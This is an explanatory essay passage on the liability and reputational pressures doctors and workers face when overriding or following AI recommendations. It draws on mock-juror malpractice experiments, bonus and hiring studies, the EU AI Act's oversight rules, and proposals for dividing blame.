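Professionals may believe they know something the model doesn't and still be wrong about its importance. The bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied all had details the algorithm lacked, but only the better judges gained from using them. A hospital could ask doctors to record a reason whenever they override a tool, then compare those reasons with later scans and biopsies to learn which ones to trust. Recording a reason would have to be quick, because a radiologist with three minutes per patient may otherwise choose the first one on the list.

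## What it costs a professional to override or follow a model

A professional deciding whether to override a model may also consider who will be blamed for a mistake. If a radiologist dismisses a warning that turns out to be correct, the software's record of that warning can become evidence in a lawsuit. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that few legal precedents address how AI changes malpractice liability in fields like radiology. Researchers have therefore asked people to act as jurors in invented cases.

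### Mock jurors and missed diagnoses

Michael Bernstein, a researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues presented malpractice cases to more than 1,300 members of the public. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed lung cancer and the patient died. The researchers randomly varied what participants read about AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Bettelheim give these results for the brain bleed:

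| What the mock jurors read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

Mock jurors considered different versions of a case in which the radiologist always made the same mistake. When the AI had found the lung cancer, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient, a larger share than when the AI had missed it.

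Overriding a correct warning therefore left the radiologist about 17 points worse off than using no AI. When the AI's result matched the radiologist's reading, the radiologist was only about six points better off than with no AI, a difference small enough to be chance in groups of this size.

Jurors have some reason to count the warning against the radiologist, because it shows that the bleed was detectable and gave the radiologist a reason to look again. But a warning means less if the tool raises many false alarms. In the German screening programme, one in 86 of the flags raised only by the software led to a confirmed cancer. A jury in a lawsuit over such a cancer might never learn about the other 85 flags.

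Hindsight was a problem for radiologists before AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's observation that once jurors can see an abnormality for themselves, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. Persuading them is harder still when software marked the abnormality before the patient came to harm.

Bettelheim reports that fewer jurors ruled against the doctor when they had data on the AI's error rate. Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI is always right, and that learning it isn't gives them more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicted it. That doesn't explain the drop from 50% to a third, because those jurors already knew the AI had missed this bleed. A low error rate may instead have made the bleed seem hard to spot, since even a tool that rarely misses bleeds had missed it.

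Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up that the same group published in March 2026. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% said the radiologist had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

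The second reading reduced the blame even though the radiologist gave the same wrong answer. It might also improve care, but if it is only a glance, as it often was in the breast department that Lebovitz and colleagues watched, a hospital could get the legal benefit without the medical one. The experiment can't show whether jurors blamed the radiologist less because of the second reading itself or because the radiologist had formed an opinion before seeing the AI's.

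These percentages don't predict real verdicts, because mock jurors read a short description, while real jurors hear from medical experts on both sides and discuss the case. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial. The differences between versions are more informative than the percentages, though a real trial would give jurors much more to think about than the AI's warning.

### Ordering a scan that the doctor thinks is unnecessary

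Bernstein worries that radiologists will respond with defensive medicine, ordering extra tests mainly to protect themselves. A doctor can have reason to do this even when confident the model is wrong.

Suppose software flags a possible brain bleed. The radiologist looks again and, taking the flag into account, puts the chance of a bleed at 0.5%. If a missed bleed is 100 times as bad for the patient as a needless follow-up scan, a scan is justified only when the chance of a bleed is above 1/101, or about 1%. At 0.5%, the radiologist should therefore not order the scan.

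Now suppose that losing a lawsuit is as bad for the radiologist as 150 needless scans, and that every missed bleed leads to a trial. Based on the mock jurors' verdicts, the chance of losing is 56% if there was no AI and 73% if the radiologist overrode a correct warning.

| What the radiologist takes into account | Cost of a miss, in needless scans | Threshold for ordering a scan |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the patient | 100 | 0.99% |
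| Harm to the patient and a possible lawsuit, with no AI | 184 | 0.54% |
| Harm to the patient and a possible lawsuit, after an AI warning | 209 | 0.48% |

Without the AI, the radiologist would not scan a patient with a 0.5% chance of a bleed, but after the AI's warning the radiologist orders the scan. Of 1,000 such patients, five have a bleed. Scanning no one would miss all five, which does as much harm as 500 needless scans, while scanning everyone means 995 needless scans. By the radiologist's own estimates, fear of blame has led to the worse decision for patients.

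Most of the change in the threshold comes from the fear of lawsuits in general, and the AI warning adds a little more. In reality most misses don't lead to a trial, which would make both effects smaller. But a patient may be more likely to sue after learning that the doctor dismissed a correct warning.

The radiologist deferred to the software because its warning changed the consequences of a mistake, but gave the prediction no more weight than they thought it deserved. A researcher looking at the hospital's records might take this for automation bias. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models this kind of effect, in which a recommendation changes a person's preferences as well as their beliefs, so they follow it too often. It proposes making recommendations less cautious and withholding them when the algorithm is least certain, though neither change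 removes the problem completely.

Most experiments on how doctors use predictions leave out the risk of being sued. In Huang and colleagues' study, Danish doctors gave an AI tool too little weight, but the patients were fictional, so the doctors faced no legal risk. The same doctors might defer to the tool more at work.

### When the AI recommends unusual treatment

Legal scholars have also worried that the law would discourage doctors from following AI. Courts have tended to favour standard care, so a doctor who harmed a patient by following unusual advice might face greater liability than one who ignored it. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment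 and added German adults and German doctors. German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts they appoint, so doctors' opinions matter more there than potential jurors' opinions.

Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI system about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. These are the average ratings, arranged by the dose she received:

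| Dose the doctor gave | US adults | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI recommended | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard, as the AI recommended | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

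All three groups gave the same dose a higher rating when the AI had recommended it. Among American adults, the AI's recommendation raised the rating of either dose by 0.42 points. The difference was statistically significant only for the standard dose among the German public, and only for the non-standard dose among German doctors.

A doctor therefore takes the greatest legal risk by overriding an AI that recommends standard care. When the AI recommends nonstandard care, accepting and rejecting its advice get similar ratings, because the AI's recommendation supports one choice and standard care supports the other. This suggests that doctors can use their own judgement more freely in such cases, and that the scholars' worry was overstated.

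The effects seem milder than in Bernstein's experiments, which may be because choosing a dose means choosing between defensible options, while missing a bleed is plainly a mistake. Every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so even the least popular decision seemed fairly reasonable. Tacconelli and colleagues used only one case and excluded nearly half of the American participants for not finishing the survey or failing attention checks. The German doctors came from four academic hospitals and may have had less specialist and courtroom experience than court-appointed experts.

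### Bonuses and reputation

Employers can penalise overrides too. Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025) covers a laboratory experiment by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam, of Frankfurt School and ESMT Berlin. Participants received an AI recommendation and chose whether to follow it, and others acting as managers set their bonuses. According to a press release on ResponseSource, managers paid less to people who overrode the AI, even when overriding led to a better decision and a better result. Participants then followed the AI more than they should have because they feared losing money.

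The press release does not give the size of the penalty or the number of participants, so it is hard to tell how much this would matter in a real job. It also does not explain why managers did this. They may have trusted the AI too much or thought that a successful override was just luck.

People can also lose out by following a model. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 freelance workers online to categorise images. The workers gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. They knew that 30% of them would be invited back at double pay, and that an evaluator would help choose them by picking those likely to be most accurate at the same task, again with AI.

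Workers switched to the AI's recommendation less often, and got fewer answers right, when they knew that the evaluator would see how often they switched as well as their final accuracy. They switched in 26.2% of cases and got 76.4% of the answers right, compared with 30.5% and 79.1% for workers who knew that the evaluator would see only their final accuracy. The workers whose switching was visible took slightly longer over their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at choosing when to switch. Telling workers that the evaluator knew about their good track records didn't solve the problem.

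The workers were right to expect a penalty. Almog later asked returning workers to rate others, and tied the raters' pay to the future accuracy of the worker each ended up with. The raters treated three extra switches to the AI's answer as slightly worse than one wrong answer. Someone who reaches the same accuracy with less help may well be more skilled, but the raters were choosing people for a job in which the AI would help again.

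*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) offers a theoretical explanation for why workers override algorithms they should follow. It assumes that highly skilled workers know things an algorithm doesn't and should sometimes override it, while less skilled workers should always follow it. An employer can then infer that someone who never overrides the algorithm is less skilled. Less skilled workers therefore sometimes override it to hide their lack of skill, and their forecasts get worse.

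The two experiments seem to conflict because the people in charge were judging different things. The managers in Kremer and colleagues' experiment rewarded particular decisions, while Almog's evaluators judged a person's ability from a summary of many decisions. A doctor could face both kinds of judgement. A court might blame them for overriding the software on one scan, and colleagues might think less of them for relying on it every day. Almog cites a study in which doctors rated colleagues who relied on generative AI as having weaker clinical skills.

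### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a rule that *Algorithmic Management with Human Oversight* (2025) describes as a response to concerns about transparency and trust. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, interpret their output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

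Article 14 warns about automation bias but not about automation neglect. It also gives people the power to override a system without settling who is liable if they use that power badly.

That question is mainly one of negligence law. Tacconelli and colleagues explain that in both the United States and Germany, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it and caused the injury. Courts increasingly ask what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances, not only what doctors usually do. As AI tools become routine, a competent doctor may be expected to consult one, but that wouldn't mean the doctor had to agree with it.

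In November 2026 the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, called for federal and state laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Bettelheim reports that the association also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

Such a shield would most clearly protect a doctor who followed bad advice. It might not help the radiologists in Bernstein's cases, because the AI was right and the harm came from overriding it. The disclosure rule could help them more, since jurors who knew the AI's error rate were more lenient.

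### Who should be responsible

The case for holding professionals responsible is that they are often the last people who can stop a mistake, and they may know something the model wasn't given. In a test by Festor and colleagues, intensive-care doctors stopped most of the dangerous doses an AI recommended. A doctor who faced no consequences for following bad advice would have less reason to check it. Engineering bodies take a similar view when they ask a senior engineer to review AI-generated designs.

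The case against holding professionals responsible is that they often have less control than they appear to. A radiologist may not have chosen the software, usually can't inspect how it works, and may have three minutes per patient. In experiments with planted errors, many experienced doctors followed wrong predictions. Bettelheim quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who argue that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator controls the technology. They found that people consistently saw doctors as more liable than AI vendors, hospitals or regulators. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article about the UK and Ireland, noted that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers liable.

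Human oversight can also give an organisation a legal defence. In 2023 families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, over an algorithm called nH Predict. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (2026) reports their allegation that the algorithm denied necessary care and that the company knew it was usually wrong. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the tool was only a guide and human reviewers made every coverage decision. The case is still open. If a company can avoid liability by pointing to a human reviewer, it has an incentive to employ one even if that person lacks the time or information to disagree with the algorithm.

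A fairer rule would divide responsibility according to what each party could have done. The developer would answer for defects and misleading claims about accuracy, the hospital for giving doctors too little time, and the doctor for ignoring evidence they had a real chance to see. Courts would still face difficult cases, such as a radiologist who only glanced at a warning because a hundred other patients were waiting.

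Dividing the blame more fairly would not remove the incentive to order needless scans, because patients usually sue over missed diagnoses rather than needless scans. A court also sees only the override that went wrong. If a radiologist had dismissed 1,000 similar warnings and 995 of them were false alarms, that record would let jurors weigh the missed diagnosis against the needless scans that other patients had avoided, though it wouldn't prove that the radiologist was careful with this patient.
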